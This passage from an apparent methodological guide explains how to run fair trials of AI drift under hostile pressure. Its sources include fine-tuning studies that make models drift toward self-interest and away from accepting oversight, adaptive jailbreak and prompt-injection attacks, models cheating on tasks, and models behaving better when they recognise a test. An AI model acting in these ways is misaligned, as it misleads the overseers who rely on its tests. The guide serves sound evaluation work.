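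The induced drift should be about as large as the difference the trial is meant to detect. Yang and colleagues checked their method by swapping the patient's gender and asking whether the patient was male, which changed 87% of one model's answers and 96% of the other's. This shows that the method can detect a large effect, but not that it could detect a small one. If a system drifted in 90% of the invented team's scenarios, that would show that the judge recognises drift, but not that 200 scenarios are enough to detect a gap of 8 points.

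The size of a positive control's effect can also change with the test conditions. In Kaplan's study of lowering running costs, two deliberately degraded arms had lost 0.59 and 1.05 points in earlier tests, and Kaplan recorded these losses as predictions for the new run. The new run used random sampling and included harder problems, and the arms lost 1.07 and 1.67 points. The order was as predicted, but both losses were much larger. A team that borrows a positive control from someone else's trial should expect similar differences.

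### Kaplan's experiment with known doses of harmful training

Kaplan's drift study of October 2026 combined a sham-modified control, null tests and a series of positive controls. It used two small open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Only Qwen can reason in writing before replying, and this reasoning can be switched off. Kaplan fine-tuned copies of each model on 6,000 medical questions with answers that were all correct, all subtly harmful, or a mixture of the two. The questions, number of examples and training settings stayed the same, so only the share of harmful answers, or dose, differed.

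The reference was the copy trained on data with 0% harmful answers, and the unmodified model was an additional arm. Compared with the unmodified model, training on correct advice alone made Llama refuse 19 percentage points fewer harmful requests, and made Qwen, with its reasoning switched off, refuse 31 points fewer. Using the unmodified model as the reference would have wrongly counted that loss as an effect of the harmful advice. Kaplan had not planned these comparisons, but their results agree with what Fraser and colleagues found.

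To measure drift, Kaplan wrote 30 scenarios about self-interest, which test whether a model declines resources, access or autonomy that its task doesn't require. Another 30 test whether it accepts being stopped or modified by its operator. Each scenario came in six wordings, and each arm answered every wording twice. A third set contained 35 plainly harmful requests. A separate language model classified the replies as aligned or not. Drift was the difference between an arm's share of aligned replies and the reference's.

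The two samples from each arm served as a null test. On self-interest, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between them excluded zero in 2 of 40 arms, the number expected by chance. It excluded zero in 1 arm on oversight and in none on harmful requests.

The smallest drift that the study could reliably detect depended on the model and the questions. On the self-interest questions, it was about 6.5 to 11 points for Llama and for Qwen with reasoning off, but about 3 points for Qwen with reasoning on, whose answers varied little because about 95% of them were aligned. For refusals, the study used only 35 harmful requests and no rewordings, so the smallest change it could reliably detect was about 11 to 23 points, which is far too large to pick up the difference in the invented trial.

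As a positive control, Kaplan compared the copies of Qwen trained on 0% and 100% harmful answers, with reasoning on. On the self-interest questions, the share of aligned replies dropped by 12 points, from 96.6% to 84.5%. A preliminary run had shown a drop of about 18 points, with an interval from about 7 to 30, so the two results are consistent. That run covered seven kinds of behaviour, and Kaplan chose self-interest and oversight for the main study because they had moved most. When a behaviour is chosen for its large effect, part of that effect is often due to chance, so reusing the old questions would probably have overstated the drift.

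The preliminary run also shows why relying on a single overall score is dangerous. The fully harmful training had no detectable effect on the combined score for all seven behaviours.

The main finding is about reasoning. The table shows the fall in aligned self-interest answers, in percentage points, compared with the copy trained on correct advice.

| Harmful share of the training answers | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
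|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on | 0.0 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 8.7 | 12.1 |
| Qwen, reasoning off | 4.7 | 15.0 | 30.4 | 36.1 | 42.9 |
| Llama | not tested | not tested | 18.6 | 26.5 | 30.6 |

At 75% harmful answers, the same Qwen weights drifted by 1.2 points with reasoning on, which is indistinguishable from no drift, and by 30.4 points with reasoning off. The model would have passed a safety test that used only the default setting, which has reasoning on.

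The exact size of the hidden drift is less certain than the table suggests. In two later runs without reasoning, the same model drifted by 20.9 and 22.9 points. But allowing just 256 tokens of reasoning in the first run still reduced the drift from 20.9 to 4.7 points, even though the limit usually cut the reasoning off.

Kaplan offers several explanations. The training examples contained no reasoning, so they may have changed mainly how Qwen answers directly. Reasoning may also allow the developer's original safety training to take effect again. Replacing the reasoning with meaningless dots seemed to hide some of the drift too, though this result was weaker. It fits the idea that simply having a reasoning phase matters. There was little sign of a model concealing bad intentions, since misaligned reasoning preceded an aligned answer in under 2% of replies.

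The definition of each arm should include its reasoning setting. If the invented team ran the standard system with reasoning off and the modified one with it on, that difference alone could account for the 8 points. Both systems need the same setting. If operators may shorten or disable reasoning to save money, the team should test both systems with and without it.

The same setting does not guarantee the same amount of reasoning. The unmodified Qwen almost never used up its 8,000-token allowance before answering. After training on correct advice, it ran out at least once on 30% of the questions, and after fully harmful training, on 40%. Kaplan discarded these attempts and asked again, up to three times. This breaks the rule of counting every run and may have hidden some drift, because the longest reasoning appeared to contain more of it. A team should therefore report how much each arm reasoned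 and what happened to the runs that never reached an answer.

This single-author study tested only two models, of 8 to 9 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. Most doses had only one training run, but the three that Kaplan repeated gave similar results. The drift came from deliberate fine-tuning, not from hostile users. The study's closest test of hostile pressure within a conversation put 100 harmful medical exchanges before each question. This did not make Qwen's answers less aligned, though it left 55 of 790 questions unanswered. It is still unknown whether reasoning hides drift equally well in larger models or under sustained pressure from a user.

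### Why the arms must run at the same time

In Kaplan's study, even the unmodified Qwen's scores varied by up to about 3 points between server instances, which are separate rented machines running the same software. The evidence that the machines caused this variation is weak. In one comparison, the gap shrank from 2.8 points to 0.3 when Kaplan excluded replies that misunderstood the question. But a team that runs each arm on a different machine cannot rule out such a gap, and 3 points would be more than a third of the effect in the invented trial.

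Hardware can change what a model writes. In the study of cheaper ways to run models, Kaplan ran one model at temperature zero on two machines, and the outputs diverged after a few hundred tokens. All the arms for a given model in that study ran on the same graphics processor. In most of the drift study, the original model and its fine-tuned versions ran side by side on one server. The exception was the series of doses with reasoning on. Given the 3-point variation there, the very small differences in the table deserve little weight.

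Customers of a commercial provider do not choose which server handles their requests. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, a routing error in August 2025 sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs, which degraded the responses. The error affected 0.8% of requests at first and 16% in the worst hour. A team that tested one arm in that hour and the other a week earlier would have compared two server configurations as well as two systems.

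The model can also change while its name stays the same. The clearest example is the reversal that Kirgis and colleagues found in ChatGPT-5 between August and October 2025. They took the August results from an existing benchmark, Spiral-Bench, and ran the same 14 opening prompts again in October. The same dated version of GPT-5 graded both sets. ChatGPT-4o, tested in the same two periods, in effect served as a control. Its balance of behaviour stayed roughly the same, which makes it unlikely that a change in the procedure caused the reversal. Fourteen conversations is a small sample, but the reversal was very large.

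The name under test was "gpt-5-chat-latest", which OpenAI's documentation says points to whichever version ChatGPT currently uses. Testers can often avoid this problem by requesting a dated version, as long as the provider keeps it available. The available version of Gemini 2.5 Pro changed twice during the design of the harmful persuasion test in *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025), and Google retired the earlier versions. In some categories, such as promoting physical violence, the newest version attempted persuasion about 50 percentage points less often than its predecessors.

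The product built around a model can change while the dated model name stays the same. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes to its coding agent in March and April 2026. The company lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium, a bug kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in some sessions, and a new line in the system prompt limited the length of answers. Combined with other prompt changes, that line hurt coding quality, and tests with it removed showed that it had caused a 3% drop on one evaluation. The changes affected different users at different times, and Anthropic's own evaluations did not reproduce the problems at first. The API was unaffected, so a trial run through it would have missed them.

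Given Kaplan's findings on reasoning, a mid-trial change in the default reasoning effort could by itself create or hide a difference in drift. The team should set the reasoning level explicitly wherever the provider allows it, and record the model version, system prompt and time of every run.

The best protection is to interleave the arms by sending each scenario to the standard and modified systems within minutes of each other, with which system goes first chosen at random. If the provider misroutes some requests or updates something shared by both systems halfway through, both arms are affected about equally. For the same reason, the standard system's drift rate from last month's trial is no substitute for running that system again.

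Interleaving does not help if the provider runs fine-tuned models on different machines from its standard ones. The sham-modified control also helps here, because it goes through the same fine-tuning service as the modified system and will usually run in the same way. The team can also repeat part of the baseline at the end of the trial. If the baseline drift rate has changed by more than expected from the null test, something other than the modification has changed, and the team needs to find out when.

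## Which hostile inputs should both systems face?

In the invented trial, the standard system drifts in 40 of the 200 hostile scenarios. It might have drifted in some of them without any pressure, because language models sometimes fail to follow their instructions. A modification that makes a system follow instructions better in general would lower its drift rate under pressure without making it better at resisting pressure. To tell these effects apart, the team also has to run both systems on calm versions of the scenarios.

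### Switching the pressure off

Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, ran calm and pressured versions of the same experiment on coding agents. Each agent worked in a small codebase, under a system prompt with a rule that favoured one value over another. For example, one rule required the agent to export raw user records because they are more useful, and the opposite rule required it to anonymise them for privacy. In the pressured runs, the code included comments with arguments against the agent's rule. Each pair of values therefore had four conditions, since both rules were tested with and without pressure. Each of three models completed ten runs of 12 tasks in each condition.

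The order of the tasks changed at random between runs. In a fixed order, one difficult task near the end could have looked like drift that builds up over time.

GPT-5 mini never broke the rule to export raw records in runs without pressure, but broke it almost every time under pressure. Another rule required the agent to write passwords into the source code for convenience. Even without pressure, GPT-5 mini and Grok Code Fast 1 broke this rule more often as the run went on, although the code contained no arguments against it. A separate check for deliberate violations did not confirm these cases, so the agents may have been unable to follow the rule consistently. Without the unpressured runs, all of these violations would have appeared to result from pressure.

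A trial of drift can use the same grid, with the two systems in place of the two rules. Suppose the invented team runs calm versions of its 200 scenarios and gets these results:

| | With pressure | Without pressure | Added by pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard system | 20% | 4% | 16 points |
| Modified system | 12% | 3% | 9 points |
| Gap | 8 points | 1 point | 7 points |

Pressure adds 16 points to the standard system's drift rate and 9 points to the modified system's. The modification therefore reduces the effect of pressure by 7 points, not 8:

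(20 − 4) − (12 − 3) = 16 − 9 = 7

Statisticians call this a difference in differences. The remaining point is an advantage that the modified system has even when nobody is pushing it.

An operator who expects hostile users will care about the 8-point gap under pressure, because drift does the same harm whatever causes it. But the claim that the modification helps a system withstand pressure depends on the 7-point difference in how much pressure raises each system's drift rate. These two figures can differ by much more. If the calm drift rates were 19% and 11%, the gap under pressure would still be 8 points, but pressure would add only one point to each system's rate, so the modification would not have improved resistance to pressure.

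The answer can also depend on whether the team subtracts the calm rate from the rate under pressure or divides by it. In the table, pressure adds 16 points to the standard system's drift rate, multiplying it by five, and adds 9 points to the modified system's, multiplying it by four. Both methods therefore favour the modified system. If the modified system's calm rate were 1% instead of 3%, pressure would add 11 points to its rate, which is still fewer than 16, but would multiply it by twelve, so dividing would favour the standard system. The team should choose one method before it sees the data. Differences in points are usually easier to translate into numbers of harmful conversations.

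Adding calm runs doubles the cost of the trial, and the 7 will usually be less precise than the 8 because it combines the random error of four drift rates instead of two. The calm version of a scenario should replace the hostile material with neutral material but keep the same task, number of turns and amount of text. Otherwise the comparison would mix the effect of pressure with the effect of a longer input. Hadeliya and colleagues found that longer input can change refusal rates by itself.

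### Who should write the scenarios

The developer of the modified system is a poor choice to write the hostile inputs. Its staff know which kinds of pressure the training covered, and even scrupulous staff will think of those kinds first. A better choice is someone who has no stake in the result and has not seen the training data.

Outsiders, though, rarely know what hostile users actually write. OpenAI points out on its alignment blog that real conversations are private, so laboratories usually cannot share them with independent researchers. Inside a company, these conversations are very useful for estimating how a new model would behave in use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* does this by removing identifying details from real conversations and holding the opening of each one fixed. A reasonable compromise is for the developer to describe the kinds of pressure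 it sees and how common each is, while an outsider writes the scenarios.

Drifting has to be clearly wrong in every hostile input, whoever writes it. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined a published set of 160 requests that were supposed to violate the usage policies of AI companies. Of the ten requests about political activities, they judged that answering one would clearly violate OpenAI's policy, answering two would clearly be allowed, and the other seven were borderline. A system that answers a permitted question has not drifted, so such items add noise or penalise the more helpful system. Kaplan checked every scenario against written criteria before using it. The right answer had to be one that no reasonable reviewer would dispute, and if it depended on who was in charge, the scenario had to make clear who that was.

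The author should also hold back some scenarios from the developer. Kaplan describes an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) in which a model learned to cheat on coding tasks and became misaligned more widely. Further safety training on chat-style prompts made it look aligned in chat tests, but it remained misaligned when it worked as an agent. A system can therefore do well on a test that resembles its training material and still behave badly elsewhere.

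The invented trial runs this risk if its scenarios resemble the conversations the team used for fine-tuning. The outside author could write 300 scenarios, give the developer a random 100 for practice, and keep the other 200 sealed until both systems are final. If the modified system then drifted in 5% of the practice scenarios and 12% of the sealed ones, the developer probably tuned it to the practice scenarios, and 12% would be the figure to report. Once a team has sent the sealed scenarios through a provider's API, the provider has a copy, so a trial of its next model needs new ones.

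### The same seeds, wording and number of turns

A finished scenario may still leave some things to chance, such as which hostile messages appear. Saebo and colleagues, for example, drew some of their hostile comments at random. If each arm gets its own draw, one may face milder pressure than the other. Both arms should therefore use the same seed for everything the test environment selects at random, as in the stock-trading simulation.

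The seed for the model's word sampling matters less. Two systems with different weights assign different probabilities to the next word, so they will soon write different text even from the same seed. Sharing the seed does no harm, but it doesn't make two runs comparable the way sharing the hostile messages does.

The wording also has to match across both arms, since even a harmless paraphrase can change a model's answers. If the team uses several wordings of a scenario, both arms should receive all of them, and the analysis should count them as one scenario.

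Identical systems can show very different rates of drift if one is given more turns than the other. A system with a 10% chance of drifting at each turn would drift in 34% of four-turn conversations and 57% of eight-turn ones. The team should set the same maximum number of turns for both systems and the same rule for stopping early. For example, if a conversation ends when one system refuses but continues when the other does, the second system has more opportunities to drift.

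### Fixed inputs and adversaries who adapt

A fixed input set consists of messages written before the trial. It is inexpensive, other laboratories can reuse it, and it gives both arms exactly the same words. But real attackers can change their approach when it fails. An adaptive adversary, either a person or another language model, revises its inputs in response to the system's behaviour.

Defences often do much worse against adaptive adversaries than against fixed attacks. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a range of defences that protect agents from malicious instructions in the material they read. For each defence, they took the most successful fixed attack and the most successful adaptive one. On one model, the fixed attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time on average and the adaptive ones 41.8%.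 On a second model, the gap was 11.5 percentage points.

Adaptation may not explain all of that gap. The fixed attacks ran on 420 cases. The adaptive attacks, which took far more resources to run, used only 40 cases that He and colleagues had chosen as vulnerable. Fixed attacks would probably also have succeeded more often on those cases.

Le, Gondi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Defense*, compared two arms, DeepSeek-V4-Flash alone and the same model with a safety filter, Llama Guard 3, under both fixed and adaptive attacks. Attacks written in advance succeeded 25.6% of the time without the filter and 8.2% with it. When an adversary adapted to each arm, the rates were 98.0% and 97.9%. A trial with fixed inputs alone would have shown a 17-point benefit from the filter, which almost completely disappeared against this adversary.

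A second adaptive procedure in the same study succeeded 50.0% of the time without the filter and 39.9% with it, so the filter still gave some protection against this weaker adversary. When an adversary almost always wins, a trial cannot show which system is better. Fixed inputs can also be too weak to show a difference. Le and colleagues left two newer models out of their main comparison on fixed inputs because attacks on those models rarely succeeded even without a defence.

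In an adaptive trial, researchers have to decide which system the adversary adapts to. If it practises on the standard system, keeps the inputs that cause drift, and then uses them on both systems, the comparison will be unfair to the standard system. In the invented trial, the standard system drifted in 40 scenarios, and the modified system drifted in 18 of those. If the adversary kept only those 40 scenarios, the drift rates would be 100% and 45%, and the modification would appear to reduce drift by 55 percentage points.

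If the adversary practised on the modified system instead, it would keep the 24 scenarios in which that system drifted. The modified system's rate would then be 100% and the standard system's 75% (18 of 24), so the modification would appear harmful. The same 400 conversations can lead to opposite conclusions because inputs selected for one system's weak points make that system look worse. In fresh runs both figures would be less extreme, since some of the drift was due to chance, but the bias would remain.

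The adversary therefore has to adapt to each arm separately, starting from the same point and with the same budget. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) did this in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* when testing defences for agents that browse the web. They refined the hostile inputs separately for each defence, for at most ten rounds, and carried nothing over between defences.

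For an equal budget, the adversary should have the same number of queries, turns per conversation and computing resources for both arms, and the same kind of information about each. If it can read how the modified system works, it should be able to read how the standard one works too. Past practice also counts, because a laboratory that has spent months developing its adversary against the standard system has given that arm a much harder test, even if both arms get ten rounds in the experiment itself.

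With an adaptive adversary, the two arms no longer receive the same messages. Each scenario still has the same goal, opening situation, budget and scoring rule in both arms, so the team can still compare them scenario by scenario.

The selection bias also affects fixed sets. A team that finds its scenarios too easy may keep only those in which the standard system drifted during a pilot run, which would favour the modified system in the same way. It should use a third system to judge difficulty. For the invented trial, the 200 fixed scenarios are a sensible main test because others can repeat it exactly. The team could then add an adaptive test, using a random sample of the scenarios if it can't run them all.

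### How many attempts count as one result

An adversary who makes ten attempts at one scenario may succeed once. The team could report that the system drifted in this scenario or that it drifted in 10% of attempts, and both statements would be true. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that many published comparisons of attack success are meaningless because the two sides counted attempts differently.

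Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to a medical trial in which researchers report the three-year survival rate on the standard treatment and the two-year survival rate on a new one. Adding patients would not make that comparison fair, because the two rates estimate different things. Two observed rates can be fairly compared only if their estimands are comparable. They call this requirement conceptual coherence and treat it as separate from measurement validity, which fails, for example, when a judge makes more errors on one system than on the other.

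One of their cases is a published comparison of two methods of attacking the same Llama 2 model. For the first method, the researchers collected 392 responses to each harmful request, eight under each of 49 settings, and used a scoring program to pick the most promising one. This came close to counting a success if any of the 392 tries worked. For the second method, they generated one response per request. The success rates were 0.89 for the first method and 0.31 for the second, and the researchers concluded that the first was more effective.

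If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the probability of at least one success in K tries is:

1 − (1 − p)^K

With p = 0.01 and K = 392, this is 1 − 0.99³⁹² ≈ 0.98, so a model that resists 99 times out of 100 would fail in almost every case. The first method may still be better, but we can't tell from the two published numbers.

Chouldechova and colleagues then ran their own experiments on Llama 2 models. A single try succeeded about 20% of the time under most settings, while the rate of at least one success in 49 tries rose with the temperature. In another set of requests, 83% succeeded at least once in 50 tries when worded plainly, with no attack method. The best of 17 specialised methods had a published rate of 88%, although a different judge had scored it.

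Two systems with the same drift rate on a single attempt can have different rates over many attempts, because the rate over many attempts also depends on how the risk is spread across scenarios. For example, two systems might both drift in 20% of single attempts. If one always drifts in a fifth of the scenarios and never in the rest, its rate after ten attempts is still 20%. If the other has a 20% chance of drifting on each attempt in every scenario, it will have drifted at least once in about 89% of them after ten attempts. A trial with one attempt per scenario would show the same rate for both systems, even though a persistent attacker would find the second far easier to defeat.

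The invented trial gave each system one attempt per scenario, so the 20% and 12% rates are comparable. If the modified system had received three attempts per scenario, and the chance per attempt were 12% in every scenario, its rate would have been 32% and it would have looked worse than the standard system. The right number of attempts depends on the deployment. A single attempt fits a customer-service tool whose users rarely try twice, while a service open to determined attackers also needs a figure for many attempts. Both arms need the same number of attempts, and the stated estimand has to include that number.

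Readers often can't check this. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed the literature and found that definitions of success were frequently ambiguous and that the published code often left out the calculation. They could not correct the comparison of 0.89 with 0.31 from existing records, so they ran new experiments. If a team logs every attempt, with its input, settings and outcome, others can recompute the drift rate for any number of attempts up to the total the team made.

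### Systems that recognise a test

Many current models can tell when they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. If a system behaves better when it recognises a test, its measured drift rate will be too low. The comparison may still rank the two arms correctly if this happens equally in both, but it becomes much more misleading if the system in one arm recognises the test more often.

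Suppose that both systems would drift in 20% of the scenarios they take for real and in 4% of those they recognise as tests. The standard system recognises none of the 200 scenarios, and the modified system recognises 100. The modified system then drifts in 20 of the scenarios it takes for real and 4 of the others, or 12% overall, compared with 20% for the standard system. The trial would show an improvement of 8 points, although the two systems would behave identically in real use. This could easily happen if the modified system's training included many artificial conversations about pressure and it learned to recognise them.

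Real comparisons have this problem. Anthropic's safety report on Claude Sonnet 5 describes it as better than Sonnet 4.6 on most measures of alignment, but also as significantly more likely than earlier models to mention that it is being tested. The improvement may be real, but these mentions make it harder to know how much of it would hold outside the tests. In Kaplan's drift study, the unmodified model and all the versions fine-tuned on medical advice mentioned being tested on 11% to 15% of questions. The figure was 34% after fine-tuning on risky financial advice and 75% with 100 harmful exchanges in the prompt. Kaplan counted these mentions using a word list chosen after seeing the data.

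Recognising a test does not always change a model's behaviour. Kaplan found essentially no correlation between how test-like a question looked and how far the answers drifted. Kaplan also cites Knecht and colleagues (2026), who found that reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested.

peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, found a large effect in one model and hardly any in its predecessor. The test gave two versions of Anthropic's Claude Fable an opportunity to cheat on a task. A line at the start of the prompt, stating that the task was part of a benchmark that "measures agent behaviour", reduced cheating from 34% to 7% in Fable 5.2, but only from 57% to 53% in Fable 5.1. The gap between the versions was therefore 23 points without the line and 46 points with it. The author calls the work tentative, since it took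 only a couple of days and used a single line chosen because it had seemed the most revealing in earlier tests.

Recognising a test can also make a system look worse. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models' decisions in safety tests with similar decisions in real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling the models that they were in a test made no significant difference. Telling them the test's purpose improved their results substantially, and telling them a false purpose made the results worse. A model's belief about a test's purpose may therefore matter more than whether it recognises the test. This could also help explain the Fable result, since the added line partly revealed what the test was measuring.

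The easiest way to measure test awareness is to count how often each arm mentions a test in its written reasoning, but this gives only a lower bound. Anthropic says that such awareness in its model Mythos 5 is "not always verbalized", and *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that every model in the study internally distinguished tests from real use at some layers of the network. If one arm writes out its reasoning and the other doesn't, the count will mostly measure that difference.

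Another approach is to ask models whether a transcript comes from a test. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models a mixture of test transcripts and real conversations, and asked up to five questions about where each one came from. They scored how reliably each model rated tests as more test-like than real conversations, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each commercial family scored highest. Researchers comparing a new version with an old one should therefore expect the two to differ in how well they recognise tests.

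With this method, questions that worked well for one model sometimes revealed much less about another, so Li and colleagues chose them separately for each model. The results also depended on which model had written the assistant's side of the real conversations. The method measures whether a model can recognise a test when asked, which it may not do unprompted.

Neither measurement shows how much recognition changes the drift rate. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) makes the same criticism of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic scored 43% of that model's audit transcripts as showing awareness of being tested that shaped a choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models, but gave little indication of whether this awareness made the behaviour better or worse, or by how much. To estimate the effect, the invented team could add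 a sentence explaining the test's purpose to a random sample of scenarios and rerun them in both arms. If this changes one system's drift rate much more than the other's, the 8-point gap may not carry over to real use. If neither rate changes, the result is reassuring but not conclusive, because both systems may already have recognised the test.

The team should report each arm's recognition rate beside its drift rate, then repeat the comparison without the scenarios that either system recognised as tests. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) similarly reports the share of answers that showed awareness of a test, for 15 models in each of four conditions. The main difference between conditions remained after those answers were excluded, and it grew slightly in several models.

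In the example with 100 recognised scenarios, this check would expose the false improvement. The modified system drifted in 20 of the 100 remaining scenarios, and the standard system would drift in about 20 of them too if they are as hard as the others. But the check works only if the system reveals that it has recognised a scenario. The remaining scenarios may also be easier or harder than those removed, so the reduced comparison should accompany the full one.

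Where possible, it is better to prevent the model from recognising the scenarios as tests. In October 2025, Anthropic chose not to publish full results from one set of extreme scenarios for Claude Haiku 4.5, because the model's responses often mentioned that it was being tested. Anthropic explained that the set consisted of many similar variants of only three scenarios (quoted in Willison, 2025). Two hundred scenarios that differ in setting, tone and length, and include the ordinary clutter of real conversations, would be harder to recognise than 200 variations on a few dramatic plots.

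## Can an automatic judge score both systems fairly?

The team in the invented trial needs verdicts on 400 conversations, which a language model can supply in minutes. The model will make mistakes, but the team may hope that they cancel out because the same model scores both systems.

Whether they do depends on two error rates. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of conversations with real drift that the judge flags. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of conversations without drift that it flags by mistake. Together they determine the drift rate that the trial will measure on average:

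expected measured rate = TPR × true rate + FPR × (1 − true rate)

Suppose the judge catches 90% of real drift in both systems and wrongly flags 2.5% of conversations without drift. Measured rates of 20% and 12% then correspond to true rates of 20% and about 10.9%. The judge's errors shrink the measured gap from 9.1 points to 8, but the better system still has the lower measured rate.

Now suppose that the modified system words its lapses so politely that the judge catches only half of them. If each system drifts in 40 of the 200 scenarios, the judge catches 36 of the standard system's lapses and 20 of the modified system's, and raises 4 false alarms for each. The totals are 40 and 24, the same as in the invented trial, even though the modification did not reduce drift.

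Equal overall accuracy does not prevent this. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems each produce a harmful answer half the time and the judge is right about 80% of each system's answers. Even so, the measured rates are 46% and 60%. Those figures imply the following counts per 100 answers:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 50 | 50 |
| Harmful answers that the judge misses | 12 | 5 |
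| Harmless answers that it flags | 8 | 15 |
| Total mistakes | 20 | 20 |
| Answers flagged as harmful | 46 | 60 |

For system A, the TPR is 76% and the FPR is 16%, so the formula gives 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.46. For system B, the TPR is 90% and the FPR is 30%, which gives 0.60.

### When errors depend on the system or the pressure

Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which Claude 2.1 had a distinctive way of replying safely that both a rule-based judge and GPT-4 often mistook for harmful. The judges rarely made this mistake with other models.

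A new version of a system can also change the judge's error rates. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) compared three model judges' verdicts on coding agents with the results of running the code. Across 20 pairs of agent versions, the judges' errors differed detectably between the two versions in 32 of 60 comparisons. In eight comparisons, the judge's scores showed a clear improvement but the test results did not. The judges also accepted failed code more often when it came from a more capable agent. In a separate test of customer-service agents, one judge reversed a nine-point gap because it penalised a procedural habit that the official score ignored.

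Hostile pressure is another source of uneven errors. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that judges that do well on ordinary harmful content can become unreliable on answers produced under attack. A team that checks its judge only on calm conversations may miss this problem.

Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, examined this question by comparing neutral and pressured prompts. Six models answered questions about films, cities and scientists that do not exist, then received a follow-up message. The automatic scorer looked good overall, with an F1 score (which combines missed cases and false alarms) of 0.916 out of 1. Its false-positive rate ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% across prompt types, but with only 48 replies per type, chance could explain those differences.

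A larger check on 300 matched cases gave clearer evidence that the result depended on the scorer. Expressing confidence in the model's knowledge produced 9.3 points more unsupported claims than a neutral follow-up, according to the automatic scorer. A separate rater put the increase at only 2.3 points, with an interval that included zero. Two other comparisons had the same direction with both scorers. Because the separate rater was also a language model, the study can't establish which scorer was right.

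If the hypothetical team runs its scenarios with and without pressure, it needs to check the judge on both systems under both conditions. Otherwise, it could mistake a change in the judge's errors for a system's resistance to pressure.

### Blinding the judge

Blinding means hiding from the judge which arm produced an output. The team replaces the system names with random codes, shuffles the conversations from both arms and scores each one in a fresh session. If the arms have different system prompts, the judge should see a common description of the assigned behaviour instead of either prompt. The team also removes formatting that only one system uses, such as a particular heading or sign-off. The same program should clean both arms' outputs, without deleting anything that affects whether an answer counts as drift.

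A simple check is to ask the judge, or a person, to guess which arm produced each conversation. If the guesses are right much more than half the time, the conversations still contain some clue to which arm produced them.

The judge may also favour text that resembles its own. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, had ten models grade answers written by Gemini 3.1 Pro. When one of the ten, Gemini 3.7 Flash, made a mistake, it almost always accepted a wrong answer rather than rejecting a right one. Vaugrante and Hagendorff suggest this may be because it prefers its own family of models. Using a judge from a developer that made neither system is a sensible precaution.

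Li tested one suspected clue, a coding agent's closing message, by randomly showing or hiding it, and found no detectable effect on how often the judges accepted failed work.

Blinding cannot remove a judge's bias towards a feature that differs between the systems. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) constructs an example in which a judge gives longer answers higher scores and a new prompt makes answers better but shorter. The true improvement is 1.5 points on a 25-point scale, yet the judge scores the new prompt 0.08 points lower. Hiding which prompt produced each answer would not correct this, because the bias depends only on the answer's length.

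### Pattern matching, models and people

The cheapest judge is a program that searches for fixed patterns. It always gives the same verdict on the same text, and anyone can inspect its rules. It works well when drift leaves an exact trace, such as a password in source code or an answer over the word limit. It works badly when two systems express the same behaviour in different words or punctuation, as with the refusal filter that missed curly apostrophes.

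Model judges handle varied wording better. Vaugrante and Hagendorff compared human toxicity ratings of 521 sentences with ratings from 120 combinations of judge model, prompt and rating scale. On a scale from 1 to 7, the model judges' average ratings were off by 0.16 points on average, while two widely used trained classifiers rated toxicity 0.82 and 1.03 points too low. On a separate set of sentences rated for positive or negative sentiment, simple word-based tools had little average bias but made larger errors on individual sentences.

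However, equally accurate model judges can differ greatly in strictness. When the ten models graded 600 answers to difficult exam questions, they were right 96.5% of the time on average. Yet on a subset where nearly all the judges agreed, some models erred only by being too lenient and others only by being too strict. A longer grading prompt reduced the share of mistakes that were too lenient from 81.3% to 52.4%. The accuracy figure is less certain because the correct verdicts came partly from the judges' own majority vote. A team should still choose the judge's model version and prompt before the trial and keep them unchanged, because changing either may change the measured drift rate.

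Teams usually check automatic judges against human ratings, but human raters also disagree with each other. In the same study, agreement between human raters was 0.86 for sentiment and only 0.68 for toxicity, where 1 is perfect agreement. People can also make different errors on different systems. Li cites research in which training a model on human feedback made people more likely to accept its wrong answers. Blind human scoring therefore needs clear criteria, at least two independent readers and a rule for resolving disagreements.

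People could read every conversation in the invented trial. At five minutes each, 400 conversations would take one reader about 33 hours. A model judge becomes more useful when the team has thousands of conversations to score, for example from an adaptive adversary.

### Errors that more scenarios cannot reduce

Judges can disagree about particular systems. One may find the modified system's caution evasive, while another finds it appropriate, so the gap depends partly on which judge the team chose. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, separated this disagreement from other errors in 350,000 judgements. For a system's average score relative to the others, the error variance is:

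σ²_δ = σ²_sj / n_j + σ²_si / n_i + σ²_sij / (n_i n_j) + σ²_e / (n_i n_j n_r)

Here n_i is the number of test items (the scenarios, in a trial of drift), n_j the number of judges and n_r the number of times each judge scores each output. The numerators are variances:

- σ²_sj is disagreement between judges about particular systems.
- σ²_si is variation in the systems' relative performance from item to item.
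- σ²_sij is disagreement between judges about particular systems on particular items.
- σ²_e is the remaining noise between repeated judgements.

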